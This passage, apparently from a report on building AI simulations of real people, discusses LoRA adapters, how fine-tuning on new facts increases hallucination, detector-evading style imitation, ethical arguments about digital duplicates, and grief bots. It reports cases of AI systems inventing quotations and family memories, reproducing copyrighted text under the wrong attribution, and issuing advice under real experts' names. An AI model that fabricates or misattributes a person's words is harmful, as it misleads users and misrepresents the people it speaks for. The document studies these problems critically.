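Suppose $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W_0$. This pair is called an adapter, and a builder can keep one model and a separate adapter for each simulated person.

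An adapter needs fewer examples to learn a person's style than to learn facts about them. In a set of a thousand answers, the person's habits of speech appear in nearly every one, while the name of a first schoolteacher may appear only once. The model has also learned to write in many styles during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to make it favour one. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier research that similarly concluded that models mostly learn the style of their fine-tuning data and little of its factual content.

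### The adapters in InterviewSim

Li and colleagues tested adapters on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each of their 100 people with plentiful interviews, they trained an adapter on about 1,375 question-and-answer pairs in three passes. They also trained one shared adapter on 530,625 pairs from all 1,000 people in a single pass. The fine-tuned models answered new interview questions with only the person's name in the prompt. For comparison, the original model answered with the name alone, and again with 100 of the person's earlier answers in the prompt.

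| Method | Contradicted known facts | Similarity to the real answer (1–5) | Personality match | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, name only | 14.7% | 2.67 | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Original model, 100 answers in the prompt | 13.8% | 2.73 | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| One adapter per person | 16.6% | 2.44 | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| One adapter for 1,000 people | 18.2% | 2.33 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

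The individual adapters, each trained on more than a thousand of one person's answers, improved personality match and multiple-choice accuracy. The personality gain is small, equivalent to one trait moving one level closer to the real person's for three people in ten. But contradictions became about an eighth more common than with the name alone, and a fifth more common than with examples in the prompt. The answers also resembled the person's real answers less than the original model's did.

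The shared adapter had nearly 400 times as much training text as each individual adapter, but it did worst on everything except multiple choice. Li and colleagues conclude that a single adapter has difficulty representing 1,000 distinct personalities. However, the shared adapter was trained on each pair only once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

GPT-4o seems to have assigned these scores. If so, a builder can compare them with the 7.1% that GPT-4.1 received with a name-only prompt. Switching to GPT-4.1 would have halved the contradictions, a much bigger change than any adapter made in either direction.

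### Picking the right answer and saying the wrong one

The same training made the model better at choosing facts about a person in a multiple-choice test but worse at stating them in open-ended responses. This can happen because the test only requires the model to rate the right option above a few wrong ones, while an open-ended response can be any possible answer, including a vague one that can't contradict anything.

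Suppose a builder fine-tunes a language model to simulate Clara Venn, an imaginary botanist who published her first paper in 1984. The table gives made-up probabilities for the model's replies to a question about when that paper was published.

| Reply | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, with no year | 60% | 10% |
| 1984 (right) | 10% | 25% |
| 1981 | 12% | 10% |
| Some other wrong year, each under 10% | 18% | 55% |

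In a multiple-choice test with 1981 and 1984 among the options, the model picks 1981 before the training and 1984 after. In conversation, it gives the right year more often after the training, but its chance of giving a wrong year also rises, from 30% to 65%.

Fine-tuning on interviews could easily lead a model to invent details. Interviewees know their own lives, so the training data contains thousands of specific answers and probably very few in which the speaker doesn't know. A model can learn to give specifics without learning the facts behind them. Li and colleagues instead suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the capacity to retain details that a prompt would supply directly. They tested neither explanation. Counting the claims in each answer would help, because if the first explanation is right, the fine-tuned model should make more claims.

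*LLiMba* (2026) gives some indirect evidence on how adapter capacity affects fabrication. It compared adapters for teaching Sardinian to a 3-billion-parameter model. With a rank-64 adapter, the model wrote fluently but confidently invented details in biographies, while with a rank-256 adapter it got them right. A second rank-256 adapter, designed to preserve more of the original model's behaviour, amplified the original's fabrications. A larger adapter may therefore help, but size isn't enough. The usual scores for fluency and training progress barely distinguished the three, so a builder who watches only those scores could easily release one that fabricates.

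### What new facts do to old ones

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, demonstrated this on Google's PaLM 2-S, which is now long obsolete. They classed a fact as known if the model ever gave it correctly over repeated attempts, and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of the two and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on the test. A straight line fitted the results well:

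$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. Take a set that is half known and half unknown. If training stops when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the others, the formula gives 40.6%. If it continues until the model has learned everything, the formula gives 36.4%. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts from the training data.

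In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They taught a small model the facts about 2,000 of them through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about people's lives. When every training question of one type, such as degree subject, was about an unfamiliar person, the model's accuracy on that type of question for familiar people fell by more than half. Accuracy fell much less when the training questions included some familiar people. A simulation trained on private letters could suffer the larger drop, because every childhood memory in the letters may be new to the model.

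Dang and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As the model learned new facts, the person's name influenced its answers less, and the rest of the question influenced them more. The errors also spread mainly to tasks with similar wording, whether or not the meaning was similar. This is discouraging for simulations, because interviewers ask everyone much the same questions.

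*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests three possible reasons why fine-tuning on new facts makes a model hallucinate. The model might learn to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact, it might run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. The researchers taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 percentage points with realistic names and about 4 with codes. Either of the first two causes should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both cases, so the result favours interference.

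Their mathematical account treats each subject as a vector $k$ inside the model. When the model learns the answer $a$ for a new subject $j$, its score for an answer $y$ about an old subject $h$ changes by roughly

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, the $u$ vectors represent answers, and $\bar u$ is the average of those vectors under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the model's representations of the two subjects overlap. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes it towards placing Milan in Greece. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so learning its country does much less harm.

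The same thing may happen with people. An adapter trained on 1,000 public figures has to keep many similar subjects apart, which would fit the shared adapter's poor results. But Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. Interference can explain why a simulation starts to get a known birthplace wrong, but not why it invents a conversation that the model never had any information about.

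### Self-distillation and freezing

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. In self-distillation, they trained the model briefly, saved a frozen copy, and then continued training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{distill}}.$$

The first term rewards learning the training answers, the second measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The other remedy was to update only the model's attention layers. The table shows results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

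| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Accuracy on old facts peaked at about 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and about 2 with self-distillation. LoRA reduced the loss only slightly. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, final accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with ordinary fine-tuning than with training on known facts alone, and 2 to 3 points lower with self-distillation.

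Dang and colleagues had success with a simpler remedy, putting familiar facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same facts in at random helped less.

Freezing would suit a builder who wants the adapter to supply only the person's voice and will put the facts in the prompt. Self-distillation would suit a builder who wants the weights to hold the facts as well. Neither study tested its methods on a simulated person, and protecting a model's general knowledge won't necessarily make it more accurate about one person's life. The methods might also weaken the voice. On ordinary instruction-following tasks, training only the attention layers gave slightly worse replies than full fine-tuning, and a penalty for departing from the earlier model could limit a distinctive style.

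### Imitations that readers preferred

Fine-tuning is much better at imitating an author's style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. Readers then saw the author's original passage beside two imitations, one by the model and one by a writer from a leading American graduate writing programme, and chose the one that better captured the style.

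The 28 readers from the writing programmes preferred the fine-tuned model's text in about 74% of these comparisons, and the 516 college-educated general readers preferred it in 80%. When models had only a prompt, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style, the published odds imply that readers from the writing programmes chose the imitation only about 29% of the time, while general readers were evenly split. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's.

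The models and the human writers all received a detailed description of what to write, so the experiment tested style, not truth. A simulation usually has to come up with the content too. Clichés and other machine habits can make an editor suspicious enough to check the source of an anecdote. Fine-tuning removed many of those signs but gave the model no way to check whether the anecdote happened. If a prompted simulation and a fine-tuned one each invented 100 stories, a detector that performed as it did here would flag 97 of the prompted simulation's stories as machine-written and 3 of the fine-tuned one's.

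The builder of a simulation needs to find out which of its sentences have a source. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text wouldn't solve this problem, because the builder already knows that a machine wrote every sentence. The fine-tuned GPT-3 that imitated Daniel Dennett posed the same problem.

### Real sentences in the wrong mouth

A fine-tuned model can also reproduce real text without attribution. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of copyrighted books not in the fine-tuning data. The models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, including unbroken runs of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average, and its longest run was 26 words.

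Liu and colleagues calculated the 90% figure by sampling 100 outputs for each passage and counting a word as reproduced if it fell within a matching run of at least five words in any of them. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a model would print nearly a whole book on request. Most of the matched text came from runs of five to nine words, but there were serious exceptions. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book.

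Fine-tuning models only on Haruki Murakami's novels led them to reproduce passages by more than 30 other authors, which they must have learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories led them to reproduce very little. A simulation of one novelist could therefore answer in another novelist's sentences, in which case the attribution would be fabricated even though the words were real.

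A model may reproduce the right author's words in the wrong context. About 40% of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described. A simulated novelist asked about marriage might repeat a line the real novelist wrote for a character in an unrelated scene, and a reader would take it for the novelist's opinion.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had used a similar training method and found little overlap between their imitations and the original passages. But they checked only one output per author, while Liu and colleagues compared 100 samples per passage with whole books. A builder should therefore search a large sample of outputs for long matches, both in the source corpus and in other people's published work. If a match is in the corpus, the simulation can present it as a quotation with its source. If it comes from somebody else, the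 builder must remove it.

### What richer fine-tuning could mean

Li and colleagues tried only two training recipes, so a better one might do less harm. There is little evidence that using more text, the most obvious change, would help. In the study of literary imitation, readers' preferences were almost unrelated to how much the author had written. That result concerns style, and nobody in these studies tested how the amount of text per person affects factual accuracy. Training on the same text more times could do more harm, as it did for PaLM 2-S when the facts were new.

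Training on several rewordings of each fact is more promising, since a fact that appears once in an interview gives the model only one chance to learn it. To teach a model about invented people, Dang and colleagues included up to 50 rewordings of each biography in its further pretraining. A builder could do the same with facts from Venn's letters, then finish the training with some facts that the model already knew. But a language model writing the rewordings might add a detail that no letter contains, and the training could then repeat that invention up to 50 times. The builder would need to check each rewording against its source, and no study in this report has tried this method on a real person.

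The most direct remedy would be to train the model to abstain by adding questions that the corpus can't answer, paired with replies that say so. Interviews lack such examples. Dang and colleagues cite research on training models to refuse unfamiliar questions, but neither adapter method in InterviewSim included such training. The added questions would have to resemble what users ask, since GPT-5's training on impossible tasks carried over only weakly to other unanswerable questions. The builder would also have to check again for unnecessary refusals.

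Larger models could respond differently to any of these methods. They store more facts about public figures before fine-tuning, so fewer facts in the interviews would be new to them, and they have more capacity to learn those that are. They also memorise more text, which increases the risk that they will reveal it. Dang and colleagues confirmed their main findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the InterviewSim result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model and may not hold for the much larger models a builder would use in late 2026.

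A builder can also use fine-tuning for the voice and retrieval for the facts. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) describes one way to train the voice, using separate adapters for content and style. Li and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models no interview passages, so they did not test this combination. A builder can test it by asking one model the same questions with passages alone, with an adapter alone and with both, and counting the unsupported and contradicted claims each time. If either count is higher with both than with passages alone, the adapter has made the answers less accurate, even if they sound more like the person.

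## Judging whether it is right to put words in a real person's mouth

Retrieval, careful instructions and a well-trained adapter can make a simulation more accurate or more lifelike, but they don't settle whether anyone should build it. Even the best simulation writes sentences that the person never said. Those sentences could wrong the person, or mislead the simulation's users or others who come across them elsewhere.

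### Three arguments against

The control argument concerns the simulated person:

1. What others believe a person has said affects how they treat that person.
2. People therefore have a strong claim to decide what goes out in their own voice.
3. A simulation produces statements in that voice which the person has never seen.
4. So running one without permission wrongs the person, even if every user knows that it is a simulation.

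Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute. Nobody can have a right to control everything others write about them, because such a right would make honest biography impossible. The premise is more plausible when it covers only first-person speech. A critic who writes that the botanist Clara Venn was careless with dates has to defend the claim, but the same claim looks like a confession when a simulated Venn makes it.

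The testimony argument concerns the audience:

1. First-hand statements are a special kind of evidence, because the speaker was there, or knows their own mind, and has to answer for what they say.
2. A simulated statement has the same form, but nobody with that knowledge has made it.
3. Listeners often can't tell the difference from the words alone.
4. So the simulation misleads them about how good their evidence is, even when the statement happens to be true.

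The record argument concerns people who never used the simulation:

1. Most people learn about a public or historical figure from text that others have copied and passed on.
2. People copy striking sentences and often leave out the notice that came with them.
3. Without the notice, a simulated sentence looks like a real one.
4. So the simulation can mislead readers who had no chance to see a label.

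How much weight this last argument deserves depends on how often invented sentences get past the people who are supposed to catch them.

### How invented quotations reached a printed book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth published in May 2026, contained quotations that the people named had never said. Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, but did not ask a chatbot to simulate any of the people in the book.

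Five days after *The Future of Truth* was published, a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Two days later the story was on the front page. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports 26 faulty quotations in the book. One attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher words she never said. Rosenbaum also writes that the software "fixed" some quotations during editing, so the 26 probably include altered quotations as well as invented ones.

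The book had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Searches had turned up broken links, false document identifiers and quotations without a source, which were easy to catch. "Some of the errors that read cleanly survived," Rosenbaum writes. This is to be expected when editors rely on something looking wrong, because they remove the clumsy inventions and the most convincing ones reach print.

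Rosenbaum has since published a new edition and confirmed the corrected Swisher quotation with her, but the copies already sold still contain the errors. The errors came to light because a reporter asked for a citation, but a sentence copied from a conversation with a simulated person may never have had a citation.

Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described a cruder case on Techdirt in June 2026. Within two months, a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist. No real person was misquoted, but the quotes could still have misled readers about what the EFF thinks.

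Steve Fuller, who wrote *Post-Truth* and was interviewed by Rosenbaum, thinks that AI's mixing of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth", according to MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026). A composite might sum up someone's position better than any single remark, but it would still be a fabricated quotation, like the invented Shambaugh quotation in Ars Technica.

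### What a label, consent or perfect accuracy would change

Builders usually defend a simulation by saying that it is labeled, that the person agreed to it, or that it is accurate. It helps to imagine each defense in its ideal form. In a perfectly accurate simulation, every recorded statement would be true, and every projected statement would be exactly what the person would have said if asked. Nobody could build such a simulation, or confirm that they had, but imagining one lets us separate the harm of misrepresenting a person from the harm of speaking for them at all.

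| Argument | With a clear label | With the person's consent | With perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Still holds | No longer holds for the uses the person agreed to | Still holds |
| Testimony | Mostly fails, if users notice the label and remember it | Still holds | Holds in part |
| Record | Still holds once someone copies the words without the label | Still holds | Holds in part |

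Labeling the text as generated removes most of the deception, but it doesn't give the simulated person any say over the text. Users also have to notice the label, and even a clear warning did not prevent every wrong answer in Kaate and colleagues' study.

If Venn consents to the simulation, she has no complaint about the uses she agreed to, but a museum visitor still doesn't know whether the story about her lecturer is true. Her consent is also less informed than it looks, because nobody knows at that point what the model will write.

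The researchers who simulated Daniel Dennett asked his permission before fine-tuning the model on his work, according to Strasser (2023) in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*. They also agreed that he would have the final say on who could use the model and which outputs they published. A person who approves a sentence before it appears adopts it as their own, much as a politician adopts a speechwriter's draft. Approving every answer is practical in an experiment with a few dozen, but not for a simulation that replies to thousands of strangers.

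Perfect accuracy could make the control argument stronger, because people decide whether to voice an opinion as well as what opinion to hold. In Herbold and colleagues' *Question Time* study, the model sometimes answered a question that the panellist had avoided. If those answers had matched the panellists' private opinions, the panellists would have had more reason to complain, because the model would have disclosed what they had chosen to keep to themselves.

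An accurate simulation also can't do what only the person could do, such as promise or apologise. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) describe a woman who felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dying. She called an AI version of her grandmother. "It felt like she was forgiving me. I know it is not real," she told them, and said it had made her feel better. Even a perfect prediction that her grandmother would have forgiven her is not forgiveness. The woman understood this and was comforted anyway, so the testimony argument is a weak objection to that call. It would be a stronger objection if she had told her relatives that her grandmother had forgiven her.

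A fabricated statement that perfectly matched a person's views would not mislead anyone about what the person thought, but it would still create false beliefs about what they said, when they said it and whether they ever chose to say it, all of which matter a great deal to a biographer.

### Invented speech that people already accept

Historians wrote speeches for real people long before language models existed. In his history of the Peloponnesian War, Thucydides explains that he could not remember speeches word for word, so he had his speakers say what he thought each occasion called for, keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had really said. Readers who know this can learn from the speeches without mistaking them for transcripts. Dramatists take more liberties and can show what it might have been like to face a decision, which historical documents rarely do.

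Satire is a harder case for the control argument. A satirist puts ridiculous words in a politician's mouth to criticise the politician, who would usually refuse permission. If consent were always necessary, the people who most deserve satire could forbid it. Premise 2 therefore needs an exception, at least for criticism of the powerful that nobody would take literally.

In a classroom, a simulated Sun Yat-sen can get students to ask questions, and the teacher can then send them to his speeches. Rehearsing an argument is perhaps the easiest use to defend. A lawyer might have a simulated judge attack a draft argument, or an essayist might ask what a known opponent would object to. A sound objection improves the draft whether or not the real person would have made it. The writer needs a good projection and has no reason to quote it as the opponent's own words. Strasser makes a similar case for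 language models as "thinking tools" for experts who can check the output, but warns that a less expert user might take all the output of a model fine-tuned on an author's work as the author's actual view.

A play differs from a simulation that answers anyone at any time mostly because somebody has read the play. Its author chose every line and has to answer for it. The whole audience hears the same lines, so a historian who spots an error can publish a correction. If a simulated Venn tells one visitor that she stole a colleague's discovery, no author chose that line, and nobody else may learn about it. The visitor also picked the topic, so the model may be making up statements about matters its builder never considered.

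A builder can make a simulation more like a play by fixing its lines in advance. A museum could generate a few hundred answers, have a named editor check them against the person's letters, and show visitors only those answers. Visitors would lose the open conversation, which is the whole attraction of many projects.

Plays and satire also corrupt the record. Shakespeare made "Et tu, Brute?" famous as Caesar's dying words, although Suetonius wrote that Caesar died without speaking and mentioned only a report of a similar phrase in Greek. Thomas named the Miranda hypothesis after a modern example, Lin-Manuel Miranda's musical *Hamilton*. The musical's audience know they are in a theatre, but someone who asks a simulated Hamilton about banking may get the stage character's outlook with no sign that it comes from fiction.

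### Counterfeit people and digital duplicates

Dennett, who agreed to a simulation of himself, also wanted to make it illegal to create or pass along what he called counterfeit people. He described them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history." His term covers any artificial being that people could mistake for a person, whether or not it copies somebody in particular. He was comparing them to counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats whoever accepts it, and enough forgeries make people stop trusting real notes too.

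His consent to the simulation doesn't have to contradict the ban, because the researchers always labelled its output as machine-generated, and an openly marked copy of a banknote is not a forgery. Strasser applies the idea to individuals and, attributing the point to an interview with Dennett, says that presenting a model's output as a quotation or paraphrase of an existing person's position is counterfeiting. On this view the wrong lies in the presentation, so a museum label reading "Venn thinks the apps are useless" would be counterfeit even if the answer were exactly right, but the label could say "a model given Venn's letters produced this answer". The rule is easy for a builder to apply because it is very close to this report's definition of a fabricated attribution.

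The rule is less helpful with a first-person simulation, where every sentence is presented as the person's own and the label appears elsewhere on the screen. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications*, raised the underlying question when they began the Dennett project, asking to what extent, if at all, it is acceptable to present a model's outputs as an author's view.

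In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*, Danaher and Nyholm (2024) propose a "minimally viable permissibility principle", meaning one that people with very different moral views could accept. It has five conditions. Suppose Venn is alive and a museum wants to simulate her.

- **Consent.** Venn must know who is copying her and why. She should be able to try the simulation before its release and veto it, and to withdraw later. A new use requires new consent.
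- **Value.** The simulation must do some good that others can recognise. Amusement is enough, but a fraudster's profit is not.
- **Transparency.** Visitors must know that they are talking to a duplicate, and too many reminders are better than too few.
- **Mitigation.** Somebody must take appropriate steps to reduce the risks, by default whoever has most control over the simulation's effects.
- **Presence.** The situation must not be one that calls for the real person. Venn could send a duplicate to greet visitors, but not to sit with her husband every evening.

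If all five conditions hold, the simulation is permissible. Danaher and Nyholm don't claim that a simulation is wrong whenever a condition fails, so satire without consent may still be acceptable on other grounds. They also don't claim that a permissible duplicate is a good idea. They think the Dennett simulation met all five conditions. They expect mitigation to be the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and a builder can quickly lose control of where a duplicate ends up. But if the conditions can be met in practice, the case for banning every duplicate is weaker.

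None of the five conditions requires the duplicate to be accurate, which is their main gap for someone worried about fabrication. Danaher and Nyholm do list faulty representations among the harms to be mitigated, but they deliberately leave open how much mitigation is appropriate. A simulated Venn could have her consent, a clear label and delighted visitors, and still invent a memory in every second answer. One way to close the gap is to make her consent better informed. Before Venn agrees, the museum could show her how many of the simulation's claims were unsupported or contradicted in a test, with the worst examples.

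Another difficulty is private use. Danaher and Nyholm consider someone who makes a duplicate of their boss to vent frustration, much as they might throw darts at the boss's picture. They reply that the duplicate is unlikely to stay private and requires far more personal data than a picture. This is a good reply when the data comes from the boss's messages, but it is less convincing when a lawyer rehearses one argument with a simulated judge based on published opinions and then deletes the conversation.

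In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and 21 colleagues (2026), including Nyholm and Schwitzgebel, try to turn such disagreements into a consensus. They treat duplicates as tools for a specific context, which people should judge by harm and proportionality, so considerations such as permission, transparency and authenticity count for more in some settings than in others. This fits the cases above fairly well. An invented joke does little damage in a comedy sketch, but an invented preference could do a great deal if a hospital were relying on the simulation to learn what an unconscious patient would want. However, this approach gives a builder less definite guidance than a list of conditions would.

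Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* calls ethical discussion "indispensable, but not sufficient" and proposes combining Danaher and Nyholm's conditions with enforceable legal rights.

### When the person is dead

A dead person can't agree to a simulation, try it out or object to its answers. Danaher and Nyholm generally advise getting permission while the person is alive. Without it, they say, builders should wait for some period after the death, and they offer the usual copyright term of about 70 years as a rough comparison. They reason that people keep some interest in what happens to their likeness, but that it probably weakens with time. They would allow exceptions, such as research on a well-known politician.

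A waiting period makes sense for the control argument, but the other two arguments don't weaken over time in the same way. Seventy years after a death, hardly anyone is left who could say "she never told that story", so the simulation's audience is easier to mislead and an invented anecdote is harder to remove from the record. Danaher and Nyholm also discuss a duplicate of John Stuart Mill that argues for tyranny. They doubt that making one would be strictly wrong, though they think a good person would avoid it. A reader could discover that distortion quickly because Mill's books are easy to find, but couldn't do the same for someone who left one box of letters.

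Testimony about atrocities shows why the passage of time alone doesn't make it right to put words in a real person's mouth. *Digital dybbuks and virtual golems* applies Danaher and Nyholm's principle to Holocaust testimony given by duplicates of survivors. A survivor's account is evidence about crimes against many people besides the speaker. If a generative duplicate added one false detail, it could give deniers a reason to attack genuine testimony, no matter how much time had passed.

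Families often give permission on a dead person's behalf, but their interests may differ from that person's. S17, a participant in Li and Lan's study, didn't tell the AI version of her grandmother about private family matters, because "family shame should not be spread". She was probably protecting her grandmother as well as the family. Another participant, S8, said she would let her father's stern and stubborn side fade from memory, because she didn't want him to be that way. Her choice may have helped her grieve, but her father might have preferred people to remember him as he was, and he had no say in the simulation.

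### Ward's argument about memory

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 3 November 2026) that simulations of the dead can change what the living remember. She calls a conversational simulation of a dead person an interactive personality construct of the dead, or IPCD. Mnemonic distortion occurs when an IPCD's misrepresentations enter our memory of someone, so that part of our idea of that person "originates in the IPCD rather than the deceased". SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains the argument with quotations from the paper.

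A simulation presents accurate and invented statements to the user in the same voice and on the same screen. Ward calls this boundary conflation and compares it to reading a biography of an author you know well. Most of it matches what you know, so you also accept the parts that are new to you. If somebody invented a few of those parts and nothing marks them, they become part of your picture of the author.

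Ward adds that people tend to overestimate how accurate language models are, that they trust a source that responds to them more than a static one, and that grief can impair their judgement. People who want only to feel close to someone can still be misled. Someone who asks a simulation of their father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought, even if they weren't looking for one.

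A user who built the simulation is in a worse position than the biography suggests, because the details they can recognise as correct are mostly the ones they typed in. Suppose someone supplies 40 facts about a grandmother, and the simulation repeats all 40 correctly and adds ten episodes that were not in the prompt. Every statement the user can check is correct, but this shows only that the model can repeat its prompt, and it is no evidence that the ten added episodes happened.

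Ward claims that simulations carry a distinctive risk of distorting memory, because the user didn't write the distortion and can't easily check it. One objection is that memory was never reliable. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist who doesn't trust memories of their own life sees no reason to trust memories of a dead loved one. Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive, and that imagining a parent's reaction or hearing a sibling's version of events can change it too. Ward's claim still seems right, because a sibling who gets a story wrong was there and can say how sure they are, while the model has no connection with the event.

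The best-known example comes from Li and Lan of Fudan University in Shanghai. They interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month. Most had used general chatbots, especially ByteDance's Doubao. One participant, S17, a 29-year-old woman, had talked to a simulation of her maternal grandmother for six months. When she showed it an old photograph, it replied, "It was very windy that day." It then said that she had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead.

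S17 had no memory of this. She wondered whether it had happened and she had forgotten, "or did the agent invent it?" The photograph may have shown a scarf, but not what the grandmother said about one. In this report's terms, the scene is a remembered episode that is unsupported but not contradicted. Unless another relative was there, S17 cannot find out whether it happened.

Li and Lan conclude that new memories generated by AI come to blur with real ones. S17's case supports a slightly weaker claim, since she noticed the gap and asked the right question. A user who accepted the scene would be a clearer case of Ward's distortion, but would have nothing unusual to report in an interview. Li and Lan don't say how many participants had a similar experience. They recruited existing users of these systems online, and they recognise that this may explain the generally positive attitudes they found.

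There is some experimental evidence that conversation with an AI can distort memory. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a conversational AI slipped small errors into its conversations with users, who formed more false memories and recalled less correct information. The AI didn't imitate anyone the users had known, so the study doesn't show how strongly a simulated grandmother would distort memory.

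Li and Lan found that mistakes sometimes protected users by reminding them that they were talking to a machine. But S9, whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things, decided that this was normal for a man of his age. S8 told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Correcting the simulation in this way makes it sound more like her father, which removes a reminder that she is talking to a machine.

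Some interviewees also described benefits. When S3 confided in a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend told her to move forward, whereas the chatbot was always available. S13 said the conversations had deepened her memories of her grandmother, many of which had been vague. Li and Lan regard such simulations as neither therapeutic nor harmful in themselves. They are most comfortable when users treat the simulation as a supplement to other ways of grieving and keep some distance from it.

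Ward also describes the risk as "contingent on design", so a builder can reduce it. One option is to have the system speak about the dead person in the third person. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) compared this with a first-person version in a study with 16 participants. Participants preferred the first person for its immediacy and the third person for engaging with memories. They worried about relying too much on the first-person version, but they often talked to the third-person version as if it were the person too, so changing the pronoun is not enough.

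It may help more to stop the system from supplying episodes at all. When shown S17's photograph, it could have said that nothing she had told it described that day and asked what she remembered, so that any story that followed would have been hers. A builder can test the system before release by showing it photographs that no document describes and counting how often it produces a memory.

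## Releasing a simulation: consent, labels and legal liability

Once strangers can use a simulation, its builder may be sued over it. Separate laws protect the commercial value of a name, customers' trust, reputations and personal data, and a builder can comply with three of them and still violate the fourth. The best-documented dispute so far concerns a writing tool that gave generated advice under the names of real authors.

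### Grammarly's Expert Review

Superhuman, which owns the writing software Grammarly, launched Expert Review in August 2025 for subscribers paying $12 a month. In the complaint that opened her lawsuit, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), the investigative journalist Julia Angwin says the software displayed the messages "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". She says that short comments such as "Lead with personal stake" appeared under her name beside the customer's text, and that customers who clicked on a comment saw a longer suggestion and a note that it was "inspired" by her.

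Angwin had given no such advice, and some of it contradicted what she would have said. According to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, one suggestion under her name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person, which she said could end a journalist's career. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Casey Newton describes trying the tool on a colleague's report of a protest. A simulated John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, recommended opening with "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air". A reporter who had not observed such details would have to invent them to follow the advice.

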